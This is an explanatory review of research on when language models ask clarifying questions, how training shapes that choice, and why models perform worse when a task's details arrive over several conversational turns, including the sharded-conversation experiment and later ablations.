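# Clarifying Questions from Language Models: How Models Are Trained to Ask, and Why They Do Worse When Instructions Arrive over Several Turns

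## Underspecified requests and why assistants tend to guess

A clarifying question is a reply in which a language model asks the user for missing information instead of answering. Suppose someone types "Plan me a weekend in Portland" into a chatbot. Oregon and Maine both have a Portland. The assistant can guess, and write an itinerary for the Oregon city because it is bigger and more people mean that one. It can hedge by writing an itinerary for each city. Or it can ask which Portland the user means before planning the weekend.

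An underspecified request leaves out something the model needs in order to do what the user wants. People leave things out all the time, mostly with good reason, since a listener can usually fill the gap. Zhang and Choi (2023) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that "She's from Boston" hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. Problems arise when the context doesn't make the meaning clear and the listener proceeds as if it did.

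A turn is one message from the user or the model, and a trajectory is all the turns from a request to its final answer. The Portland trajectory has two turns if the assistant guesses and four if it asks one question. Real users are slow and expensive to recruit, so most experiments on clarification use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user. The simulator has an intention hidden from the assistant, such as Maine, and replies to whatever the assistant asks. Users may also add details over several messages without being asked. Models do worse in that case than when they get everything at once, and researchers call this shortfall the multi-turn gap.

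### When a question pays

Suppose the user means Oregon with probability 0.6. A correct itinerary is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts c, which represents the user's time and annoyance on the same scale. Guessing Oregon averages 0.6 and asking gives 1 − c, so asking is better when c is less than 0.4. If the likelier reading has probability 0.98, asking is better only when c is less than 0.02, and the assistant should just answer.

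The same calculation applies to hedging, where the assistant answers both interpretations of the request. A hedge includes the right answer whichever one the user meant, so its value is 1 minus a penalty for having to read past the wrong answer. For a weather forecast, the penalty is one extra line of text, and hedging is probably better than asking. It probably isn't better when the answer would be two full itineraries or two versions of a long program.

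The gain from asking a clarifying question depends heavily on how much more common one reading of the request is than the others. Zhang and Choi gave models ambiguous trivia questions, such as who wins at the end of *Friday Night Lights* (a film, a book or a television series), along with a ready-made clarifying question and the user's answer to it. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally, and from 51.8% to 61.8% when the readings were weighted by what people had actually meant. The second comparison is closer to real use, and the gain is smaller because a guess already catches the common reading. Zhang and Choi also note that a model may be unsure either because the request is ambiguous or because the model lacks the fact. Asking the user helps only with ambiguity, so low confidence alone is a poor reason to ask.

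The rule assumes that the user can answer, and that the model then gets the answer right. Neither is safe.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark whose scoring closely resembles the rule above. A model gets 1 point for settling on the reading the simulated user has in mind, and loses points for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes and for questions that lead nowhere. Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged a reward of 0.57 with a cooperative user, 0.43 with a vague one and 0.40 with one who contradicts himself, while its average number of questioning turns rose from 1.1 to 2.3. Llama 4 Maverick's reward fell less, from 0.56 to 0.49. Long responses can also lower the reward sharply. K2-Think V2 found the right reading in 74% of dialogues, close to GPT-4.1's 79%, but its average reward was −4.24 against GPT-4.1's 0.66. It took about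 four turns where GPT-4.1 took 1.2, and it also wrote far more per turn, so its low reward reflects wordiness at least as much as too many questions.

The second assumption fails more badly. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PACIFIC, a set of ambiguous and clear multi-turn questions about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards, they correctly asked on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns and did barely worse on the clear ones. But after asking, they gave the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time.

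How that changes the rule depends on why the model fails. If the model is bad at the task and would be right only 28% of the time even when the request is clear, guessing becomes less valuable too. The guess is then worth 0.6 × 0.28 and the question 0.28 − c, so asking is better only when c is below about 0.11. If the model fails because it asked about the wrong thing or misread the reply, the guess is still worth 0.6 and asking is never better. Su and Healey suspect that some of the failures are of this second kind, noting that a model may correctly decide to ask and still ask the wrong question. Their evidence comes from one financial dataset and small models, so the exact percentages may not hold for other data or larger models.

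### What conversation logs show

Early evidence that assistants guess comes from Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 sort them by how much was missing. GPT-4 classified more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning they are hard to answer well without the missing facts. One was "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car", which doesn't name a city.

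They then had GPT-4 answer with its default settings and sorted the replies into five categories, which extend the three above: refusing, answering directly, hedging, clarifying (three questions at most) and interrogating (more than three). Direct answers were by far the most common at every level of missing information, though hedges and questions increased as more was missing.

The 23% figure is the less reliable of these two findings. When Herlihy and colleagues tested the query sorter on made-up recommendation requests, it was right 62% of the time and caught only 14% of the critical cases. The true share might therefore be above 23%, but the test might also mean little. They counted a request as critical whenever it revealed at most one of the user's four requirements, and a person could reasonably call some of those requests answerable. The finding that GPT-4 mostly answered directly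 is better supported, because the sorter for replies agreed with human labels 81% of the time.

The same work tested whether asking would have helped. Simulated users wanted a film that met requirements on genre, release period, audience and running time, but revealed only some of those requirements. Replies that opened with a few questions scored nothing at the first step, but by the second they scored higher than direct answers, especially when the request had revealed the least. GPT-4's recommendations improved when a system message told it to ask about important factors that were missing. Its responses barely changed when a vaguer message told it to consider whether it had enough information.

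These results are for GPT-4 in 2024 and are now dated. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a larger log study, labelled turns from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. However, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the chatbots and in 3% with the human assistants. The tasks were not the same, since the human assistants handled narrower requests, but the corrections are better evidence of wrong guesses than the low rate of questions is.

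Current models do ask clarifying questions, at least when the ambiguity is plain. Most models tested on RegretBench averaged between one and two questioning turns per request, but K2-V2 almost never asked and found the correct interpretation only 39% of the time. Every request in RegretBench is ambiguous, and Ta and colleagues kept only those whose ambiguity shows in the wording, so the benchmark does not test the harder task of noticing ambiguity that the wording doesn't reveal. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026), a paper on subjective preferences, still described clarifying behaviour as "scarce in practice".

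### How training shapes the choice

Developers have a few standard ways to change how a model handles a request like the Portland one. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. To teach a model to ask, developers collect ambiguous requests and pair each with a clarifying question as the example reply. The examples include only good replies, so the model gets no signal about which plausible alternatives are worse.

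A preference pair supplies that signal. It consists of two replies to the same prompt, one marked better by a person or by another model. The question "Oregon or Maine?" might be the winner and the Oregon itinerary the loser, or the other way round. The older way to use such pairs was to train a separate reward model that predicts the marks, and then to use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards replies with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For one pair the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

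loss = −ln σ( β × (W − L) )

Here W is the log-ratio of the winning reply, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model now gives that reply to the probability a frozen copy from before this training gives it. L is the same quantity for the losing reply. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

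At the start the model and its copy are identical, so W and L are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has brought W to +2 and L to −3. The winner is then about seven times as likely as it was at the start, and the loser about a twentieth as likely. The difference between W and L is 5, which multiplied by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss has fallen to about 0.47. The updates also get smaller, because DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way.

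Only the difference between W and L matters. Values of −1 and −6 give the same 0.47, even though the winner has become less likely than before. So a model that has learned to rank a question above one particular guess has not necessarily become more likely to ask.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses scores instead of pairs. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and a reward function scores each. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely. Suppose a user means Oregon and the model writes four replies. Two itineraries for Maine score 0, one for Oregon scores 1, and a question that leads to the right plan scores 0.9 after a penalty for asking.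 The adjusted scores are about −1.0, −1.0, +1.1 and +0.9. The correct guess scores higher than the question here, and asking has the higher average score only over many users, some of whom mean Maine. GRPO is on-policy, which means it trains on replies sampled from the current model, whereas DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs. A model that never asks questions therefore gives GRPO none to reward.

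### The single-reply labelling hypothesis

Whatever the method, the model learns to give the kind of replies that annotators rank highly. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that the usual way of ranking replies favours guesses. Annotators rank candidates for the next reply without seeing how the conversation would continue. In the Portland example, an annotator compares an itinerary that is right with probability 0.6 with a question that carries the penalty c and would only bring a benefit in the next exchange. The guess therefore wins whatever the value of c.

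Herlihy and colleagues make the same argument and add that annotators are not the users. Annotators may misjudge what users want, and they may like long replies that cover every case because they do not have to use them. Both papers present the idea as a guess, with Zhang and colleagues writing "we speculate" and Herlihy and colleagues "we conjecture". The log study does not test the idea, since logs from a finished model cannot show which stage of training produced its habits.

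Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) test this more closely in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They trained the open model Mistral 7B first with SFT and then with DPO, saving ten versions during each stage. Each version wrote the supporter's turns in real emotional-support conversations, and they compared where it asked questions with where the human supporter had. More SFT made no difference to the agreement between them, but more DPO made it worse, with a correlation of −0.78 between DPO steps and agreement on clarifying questions. As the hypothesis predicts, questions were less common in the preferred replies in the preference data (13.77%) than in the rejected ones (18.35%).

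That evidence is suggestive but limited. The preferences in that dataset came from a model, so they are weak evidence about human annotators, and the search counted all questions, not only clarifying ones. The share of Mistral's turns that contained a clarifying question rose after DPO, from 0.47% to 0.93%, still well below the human supporters' 3%, but the model asked in the wrong places. A second set of models, trained on human preferences, also agreed less with the human supporters after DPO. Their agreement fell by about 42% on average, though that average also includes follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

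Another explanation is that models learn to guess before any preference labels are used. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) observes that models "overhedge or implicitly guess" and attributes this partly to pretraining and SFT, which train models to predict text rather than to converse well. The SFT data in the Mistral experiment is consistent with this, since the assistant asked a question in fewer than 12% of the examples. Both causes could well be at work. Separating them would require keeping the model and the requests fixed and changing only how the replies are labelled. Zhang and colleagues come close to this by labelling a question according to the answer it leads to.

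## The sharded-conversation experiment: one task told over several turns

A wrong guess does little harm if the model drops it once the user supplies the missing detail. Someone who gets an itinerary for Portland, Oregon, can reply that they meant Maine. The harm from guessing therefore depends on how well models recover, which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split instructions from standard benchmark tasks into pieces and had a simulated user give the model the pieces one turn at a time. Scores fell by 39% on average. A revised version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) appeared under the same title at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and won one of its two outstanding-paper awards.

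Laban and colleagues call the pieces shards. They use "lost in conversation" to describe both the fall in scores and the models' failure to recover from an early mistake.

### From one instruction to five shards

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems. Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight with his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. After sharding, the problem runs roughly like this:

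1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth shard, a model can divide 60 by 20 and answer "three hours". That answer is reasonable given the first four shards, but the fifth makes it wrong.

Sharding takes four steps. A language model first splits the instruction into non-overlapping segments, each with one piece of information. Instructions with fewer than three segments are discarded. The model then turns the segment that states the overall aim into the first shard, and rewords the rest so that each makes sense alone and in any order.

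The third step checks that no information was lost. Laban and colleagues ran ten attempts at the original instruction, ten at a single prompt listing all the shards, and ten at the same list with every shard after the first shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both lists scored at least 80% of the original's average. If a model solved the original snowball problem in all ten attempts, it would have to solve it at least eight times from each list. In the last step, two members of the team reviewed every remaining instruction by hand and merged, split, reworded or rejected shards. The manual work took about three hours per 100 instructions.

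### How the simulated conversation runs

GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has the whole list of shards. It opens with the first one, and the model under test can reply in any form. Another GPT-4o-mini prompt then sorts the reply into one of seven types: refusing, answering, hedging, clarifying, interrogating, general discussion or an empty reply. Laban and colleagues adapted these from the categories that Herlihy and colleagues used on GPT-4's replies. If the reply is an answer attempt, a further prompt extracts the answer, such as a number or a block of code, and a scoring program checks it. A correct answer ends the conversation. Otherwise the user reveals another shard, until none are left.

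The simulated user chooses the next shard to suit the conversation. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user says 60. If the model asks about something that no shard covers, such as the weather, the user says something like "I don't know" and reveals no shard. The simulated user's prompt describes a lazy person in a hurry who writes short messages and never asks questions. The model under test gets any background it needs, such as the layout of a database, but isn't told that the details will come in pieces.

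Each conversation gets the score of its best attempt. A model that answers after every shard gets five attempts at the snowball problem, while a model given the whole problem at once gets one.

Simulation errors are probably too rare to matter much. The team checked conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid. Errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

The experiment compares five ways of delivering the same task:

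| Condition | What the model receives | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one turn | Baseline |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a bulleted list in one turn | Shows whether the rewording alone lowers scores |
| SHARDED | At most one new shard per turn | The underspecified conversation |
| RECAP | A SHARDED conversation, then a last turn that repeats every shard | Shows whether a final reminder repairs the answer |
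| SNOWBALL | A new shard each turn, along with all the earlier ones | Shows whether constant reminders help |

CONCAT is the important control. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the shards contain all the facts it needs in a form it can use, so the problem must come from receiving them over several turns.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Models give different replies to the same prompt, so Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model in each of the three main conditions, FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED. Call the scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, where N is the number of runs. Three measures follow:

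average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is close to the best a model can do on an instruction, and unreliability is the difference in performance between a very good run and a very bad one. Both are calculated for each instruction, then averaged across instructions.

Suppose a model solves nine of ten problems in every run and never solves the tenth. Then P is 90, A is 90 and U is 0. Now suppose P falls to 60. If the model solves six problems every time and the other four never, A also falls to 60 and U stays at 0, because the model has lost the ability to solve three problems it used to solve. If it instead solves each of the nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, A stays at 90 and U rises to 90, because the model can still solve all nine but a user who asks once can't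 count on a correct answer.

Unreliability (U) is a coarse measure when answers are either right or wrong. A problem solved in six runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so it counts as completely unreliable. A problem solved in three runs out of ten gets the same score. When a model that nearly always succeeded starts failing often, U must rise unless the failures are concentrated in the same few problems. A rise in U therefore partly reflects the same failures that lower average performance (P). Aptitude is more informative because it shows whether the model still solves the problem in some of its runs.

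### Results for 15 models

The main experiment covered six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each. Four have right or wrong answers: writing Python functions (Code), writing database queries (Database), writing commands for other software (Actions) and solving word problems (Math). The other two are scored on a scale. Data-to-text asks for a table caption, which is scored on how closely its wording matches captions written by people. Summary asks for a summary, with citations, of about 20 documents, and a language model grades it. In these two tasks every reply counts as an answer attempt, so a model can't put off answering.

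Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. Every model scored lower on SHARDED than on FULL in every task it took, except that Cohere's Command-A scored about the same on Data-to-text (27.9 against 27.7). GPT-4.1's results are typical:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SHARDED as a share of FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
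| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75.2% |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49.5% |
| Actions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66.4% |
| Data-to-text | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52.4% |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77.1% |
| Summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50.2% |

The six shares average 61.8%, so GPT-4.1 lost an average of 38.2% of its score. The same calculation for all 15 models gives an average of 61%, hence the 39% drop. Because the calculation averages ratios, each task counts equally, however low its scores are. GPT-4.1's 13-point loss on Summary affects the average about as much as its 47-point loss on Database.

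Laban and colleagues also write that performance falls from 90% to 65%. That 25-point fall is a relative drop of only 28%, so it is a different summary from the 39% figure. It can't be based on averages over all six tasks, because even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 78 on FULL. The 39% is safer to quote, since it follows directly from the scores for each model and task.

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the drop. The two are close partly because the 80% check had already removed instructions that models did badly on when given them as a list. Smaller models lost more from the rewording. OLMo 2 13B's CONCAT score, for example, was 86.5% of its FULL score.

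Stronger models kept about the same share of their scores as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its FULL performance and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%. These are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84% of its score on Code but only 35% on Actions.

Aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from roughly 24 points to 50. For GPT-4.1, aptitude went from 82 to 71 and unreliability from 14 to 47. So the model mostly fails on problems it can still solve in a good run. Unreliability rose less for weak models because they were already unreliable on FULL. Llama 3.1 8B's went from 49 to 56.

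### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

An obvious fix is to remind the model of what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried RECAP and SNOWBALL with two models on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

SNOWBALL closes about 18% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o and about 31% for GPT-4o-mini (the paper's text gives 15–20%). RECAP closes about half of the gap, but it has little practical use because an application can't know which of the user's messages will be the last.

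The RECAP result is more useful as a clue to the cause. Its last turn repeats every shard, so the model has the same information in one message as in CONCAT. If GPT-4o handled that message as well as a fresh CONCAT prompt, it would score at least 90.9, since correct answers from earlier in the conversation also count, but it scored 76.6. Something in the earlier conversation is probably still lowering the score, and the model's own wrong answers are the obvious candidate. Other researchers have since tested this by editing a model's past replies.

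Lowering the temperature doesn't fix the problem either. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Setting it to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on FULL, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on SHARDED. Setting the simulated user's temperature to 0 as well brought the SHARDED figure down to 29.7. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability on SHARDED didn't improve until the user's temperature was lowered too. Even at 0, small rounding differences in the hardware can occasionally change a token. That rarely matters in a single reply, but in a conversation one changed word can lead to a different response from the user, and two runs of the same task then diverge.

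The team added one sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt, saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. This barely changed its mean score on SHARDED, which rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its Code score rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but its Actions score fell from 65.0 to 59.0. A vague hint had done equally little for GPT-4 in the tests by Herlihy and colleagues.

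When a conversation goes badly, Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to gather everything they have said into one instruction, then paste it into a new chat. The CONCAT scores support this advice, though it depends on the model making an accurate list. Changing the model can help much more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SHARDED tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

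### How many turns it takes, and for which tasks

Few people split a request into five or more tiny pieces, so the drop in performance might come from cutting the instructions so finely. To test this, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with exactly eight shards each and gradually merged the shards, producing versions with one to eight shards that all contained the same information.

Two shards were enough to lower the reliability and aptitude of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with everything in one prompt to 49 with two shards, and its aptitude fell from 100 to 87. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 to 45, and its aptitude fell from 90 to 68. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of shards makes no major difference to reliability once there are at least two. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability was 65 with three shards and 56 with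 eight, but it fits GPT-4o less well, because its unreliability kept rising and reached 71 with eight shards.

The researchers caution that the sharp drop at two shards may not carry over to simple requests. An instruction with eight shards is more complex than their usual instruction, which has three to five, so each half of a two-shard version still contains a lot. A mix of simpler and harder instructions would probably show a more gradual decline.

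A seventh task showed no drop from FULL to SHARDED. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence passages from German into English, with two new sentences arriving each turn. GPT-4o scored 35.9 on FULL, 38.5 on CONCAT and 40.9 on SHARDED, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7, 43.4 and 42.1. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation and may miss problems that appear only across a whole passage. Even so, spreading a task over several turns is clearly not enough on its own to make a model do worse.

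Translation differs because the model can do it in parts. Once it has translated the first two sentences, the next two rarely require changes to them. In the snowball problem, by contrast, the melting rate changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues expect a drop in performance when a task involves writing something new, has at least three separate requirements, and can't be finished one part at a time.

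### Four behaviours that may explain the drop

Laban and colleagues examined their logs and attributed the models' worse performance over several turns to four behaviors: answering too early, building on earlier wrong answers, neglecting the middle of the conversation, and writing too much.

To study the effect of answering early, the researchers grouped conversations by how far along they were when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for Code and Math, because in the other four tasks models nearly always answered in the first turn.

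| First answer attempt, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| 80–100% | 64.4 |

Their explanation is that an early answer contains made-up details, which then conflict with what the user says later. In one logged conversation, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and gives each a calorie count. Later the user says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model adds these to its invented list. It eventually calculates both amounts correctly, 40,000 and 45,000 calories, but in different turns. Its last reply gives only the calories for the muffins instead of the correct total of 85,000.

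The table shows only a correlation, though. The experiment didn't control when the models answered, and some instructions may both invite an early answer and be harder to get right. The way conversations end could also exaggerate the pattern. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so if position is measured as a share of the turns that actually took place, every conversation where the model's first attempt is correct falls in the last group. The pattern also isn't perfectly regular, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 in the fourth group and 50.2 in the last.

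The evidence on whether models build on their old answers comes from answer length. In three of the four tasks where the team measured this, the first attempt in a SHARDED conversation was about as long as a single-turn answer. Later attempts kept growing, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers on FULL or CONCAT. Correct Python programs were longer too, averaging 850 characters on SHARDED and 668 on FULL. This fits the idea that models patch an earlier answer when they should start afresh, but the extra length could also come from models responding to each new message separately.

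The Summary task shows which turns a model draws on, because each turn adds new documents and the summary must cite its sources. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third. Laban and colleagues call this loss-in-middle-turns, after a similar, well-known pattern in long single prompts.

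To test the effect of wordiness, the researchers sorted the ten runs of each instruction by the average length of the model's replies. The shortest fifth scored 40.7 on average and the longest fifth 35.6. The gap was larger on Code, at 55.3 against 42.5, but on Actions the shortest replies did worst. This comparison is fairer than the one for early answers because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction, so hard instructions can't produce the difference. The effect is also much smaller. Longer replies may not be the cause of the lower scores, since a run that is already going badly might lead to longer replies.

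### What SHARDED does and doesn't measure

The simulated user volunteers the facts whether or not the model asks for them. A model could reply "OK, go on" to the first four shards of the snowball problem, solve it after the fifth and get full marks without asking a question. A good question may bring a useful fact forward by a turn or two, and a pointless one carries no penalty, so c would be zero in the rule for when a question is worth asking. SHARDED therefore mainly tests whether a model can combine facts from several messages, and is a weak test of whether it notices what is missing and asks for it.

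A model that holds back its answer risks never giving one, because the conversation ends after its reply to the last shard, and it isn't told which shard is last. To do well, it has to recognise when it has enough information to answer. If it responds to the melting rate by asking whether there is anything else, it scores 0.

Laban and colleagues think their test underestimates how often models get lost with real users. It scores a model's best attempt in each conversation, so a lucky early guess gets credit. The simulated user also reveals every fact by the end, and never changes their mind or gives up. By contrast, Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

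The simulated user may be harder to work with than a real one in one respect, because it rarely points out mistakes. If the model answers "three hours", the simulated user's next message is that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, whereas a person might say that the answer is wrong because it ignores the melting. A direct correction could help the model drop its guess. It is therefore hard to say, without testing real users, whether the true gap is larger or smaller than 39%. The main tasks were all in English and had answers that are easy to check, so the results may not apply to open-ended work such as creative writing.

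### The 2026 retest

The newest of the 15 models date from April 2025, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) mentions concerns about "dated models" but considers the method and conclusions still relevant to current models.

Laban's team reran the six tasks in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The main public source for the results is a short news item in The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, which cites a post on X. According to that item, the drop had shrunk from the original 39% to 33%. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the official page for the code and the paper, still lists only the 39% figure.

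The improvement may be smaller than those two numbers suggest. The Decoder describes the retest as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the original 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. The 2025 models lost about 36% relative to CONCAT. If that description is right, newer models lose about three points less, rather than the six points less they would if both figures used FULL.

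## Tests of why performance falls across turns

The four behaviours that Laban and colleagues found in their logs are correlated with the fall in performance. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of a conversation, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. Several teams did this in 2026, and between them they tested whether a model's earlier replies mislead it, whether it misreads what the user wants, and whether some of the loss comes from rewording the task.

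### Blanking out the model's own replies

When a chatbot answers the fifth message of a conversation, its input includes its four earlier replies as well as the user's messages. In the snowball problem, one of those replies may say "three hours". *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies lower its performance. The researchers took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. They left the user's messages unchanged.

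The test covered five models on the six sharded tasks, and every model scored lower on SHARDED than on FULL. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5, which had the best FULL score, lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. These figures aren't comparable with the original 39% drop, which is a relative loss and counts the best attempt in each conversation, whereas Li and colleagues score only the last reply.

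Blanking the replies raised the average score by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale across 2,973 conversations. The five gaps average 18.6 points, so blanking recovered only about 15% of the loss.

The effect of removing a model's old replies varied widely between models. DeepSeek's score fell by 14.9 points. The average weights every model equally, so the other four must have gained about 7 points on average, roughly 40% of their gap. The effect also varied by task. Actions scores rose by 22.3 points, with gains for all five models, while Code scores fell by 13.3, with losses for four. One possible reason is that an unfinished program is still a useful draft, whereas a model that sees its earlier command with invented settings mostly repeats them.

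On the four right-or-wrong tasks, blanking old replies fixed 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed (51%) and broke 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded (15%). The net gain is 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points. An application that deleted every old reply would therefore also break a fair number of conversations that would have succeeded.

Blanking also shortens the input, and long inputs can make models worse whatever they contain. To check this, the team took 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each blanked reply had as many words as the original. Scores rose by .068 with the long filler and by .069 with the single word, so length doesn't explain the gain. Because the team matched word counts, the token counts matched only approximately.

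Luck is another possible explanation, since a second attempt at a failed conversation sometimes succeeds even if nothing has changed. To test this, the team took 40 Qwen3-14B conversations and compared blanking with rerunning the last reply. Blanking scored 35.8 points higher, so luck can't be the whole explanation. But the 40 came from conversations that had gone wrong, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about conversations in general.

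### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also looked for the replies that lower performance. They replaced one reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model rewrite its later replies. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done much better on FULL than on SHARDED.

In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit raised the final score. Among the 157 with right-or-wrong answers, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned a failure into a success.

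These percentages overstate the effect of the edits, because each conversation got about six edits and counted as a success if any one of them helped. The conversations graded right or wrong had also all scored 0 already, so no edit could lower their scores. Of the individual edits, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. The team again ran a control, in which Qwen3-14B rewrote the later replies in 40 of its conversations without any edit. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average than these reruns, with 57 edits doing better, 127 the same and 35 worse. Editing a single reply therefore has a real effect, but part of the 63.7% comes from having about six more tries.

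The harmful replies are hard to pick out in advance. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (−0.005), so a rule of deleting the oldest or newest replies wouldn't work. The results also weren't fully repeatable. The team took the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and reran it twice, and 43 of the 60 edits gave the same kind of result all three times.

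### Larger effects in smaller models

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, ran nearly the same test on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, and found a much larger recovery. They kept the user's messages and deleted all the earlier replies before the model wrote its last one:

| Task | FULL | SHARDED, old replies kept | SHARDED, old replies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 82.2 | 16.8 | 54.5 |
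| Database | 61.2 | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| Math | 89.1 | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Code | 84.8 | 74.4 | 79.9 |

The average gain is 16.5 points, about half of the gap to FULL. The share is approximate because the FULL scores come from a separate run with a slightly different scoring procedure. Actions gained the most here too, but Code improved slightly instead of getting worse. Li and colleagues found a gain of only 5.6 points on the same four tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. Old replies probably harm some models more than others, so a single figure for their share of the multi-turn gap would be misleading.

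The clearest proof that an old reply can mislead a model comes from a test without sharding. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems, on which it scored 90.2. When they added a wrong solution to each problem as though the model had written it earlier, the score fell to 33.0, even though the problems were still complete and their wording hadn't changed. When the same wrong number appeared as a hint from the user, the score fell only to 63.1. The two insertions had different formats, and Lin and colleagues warn against concluding from this comparison that models give more weight to their own replies than to what users tell them.

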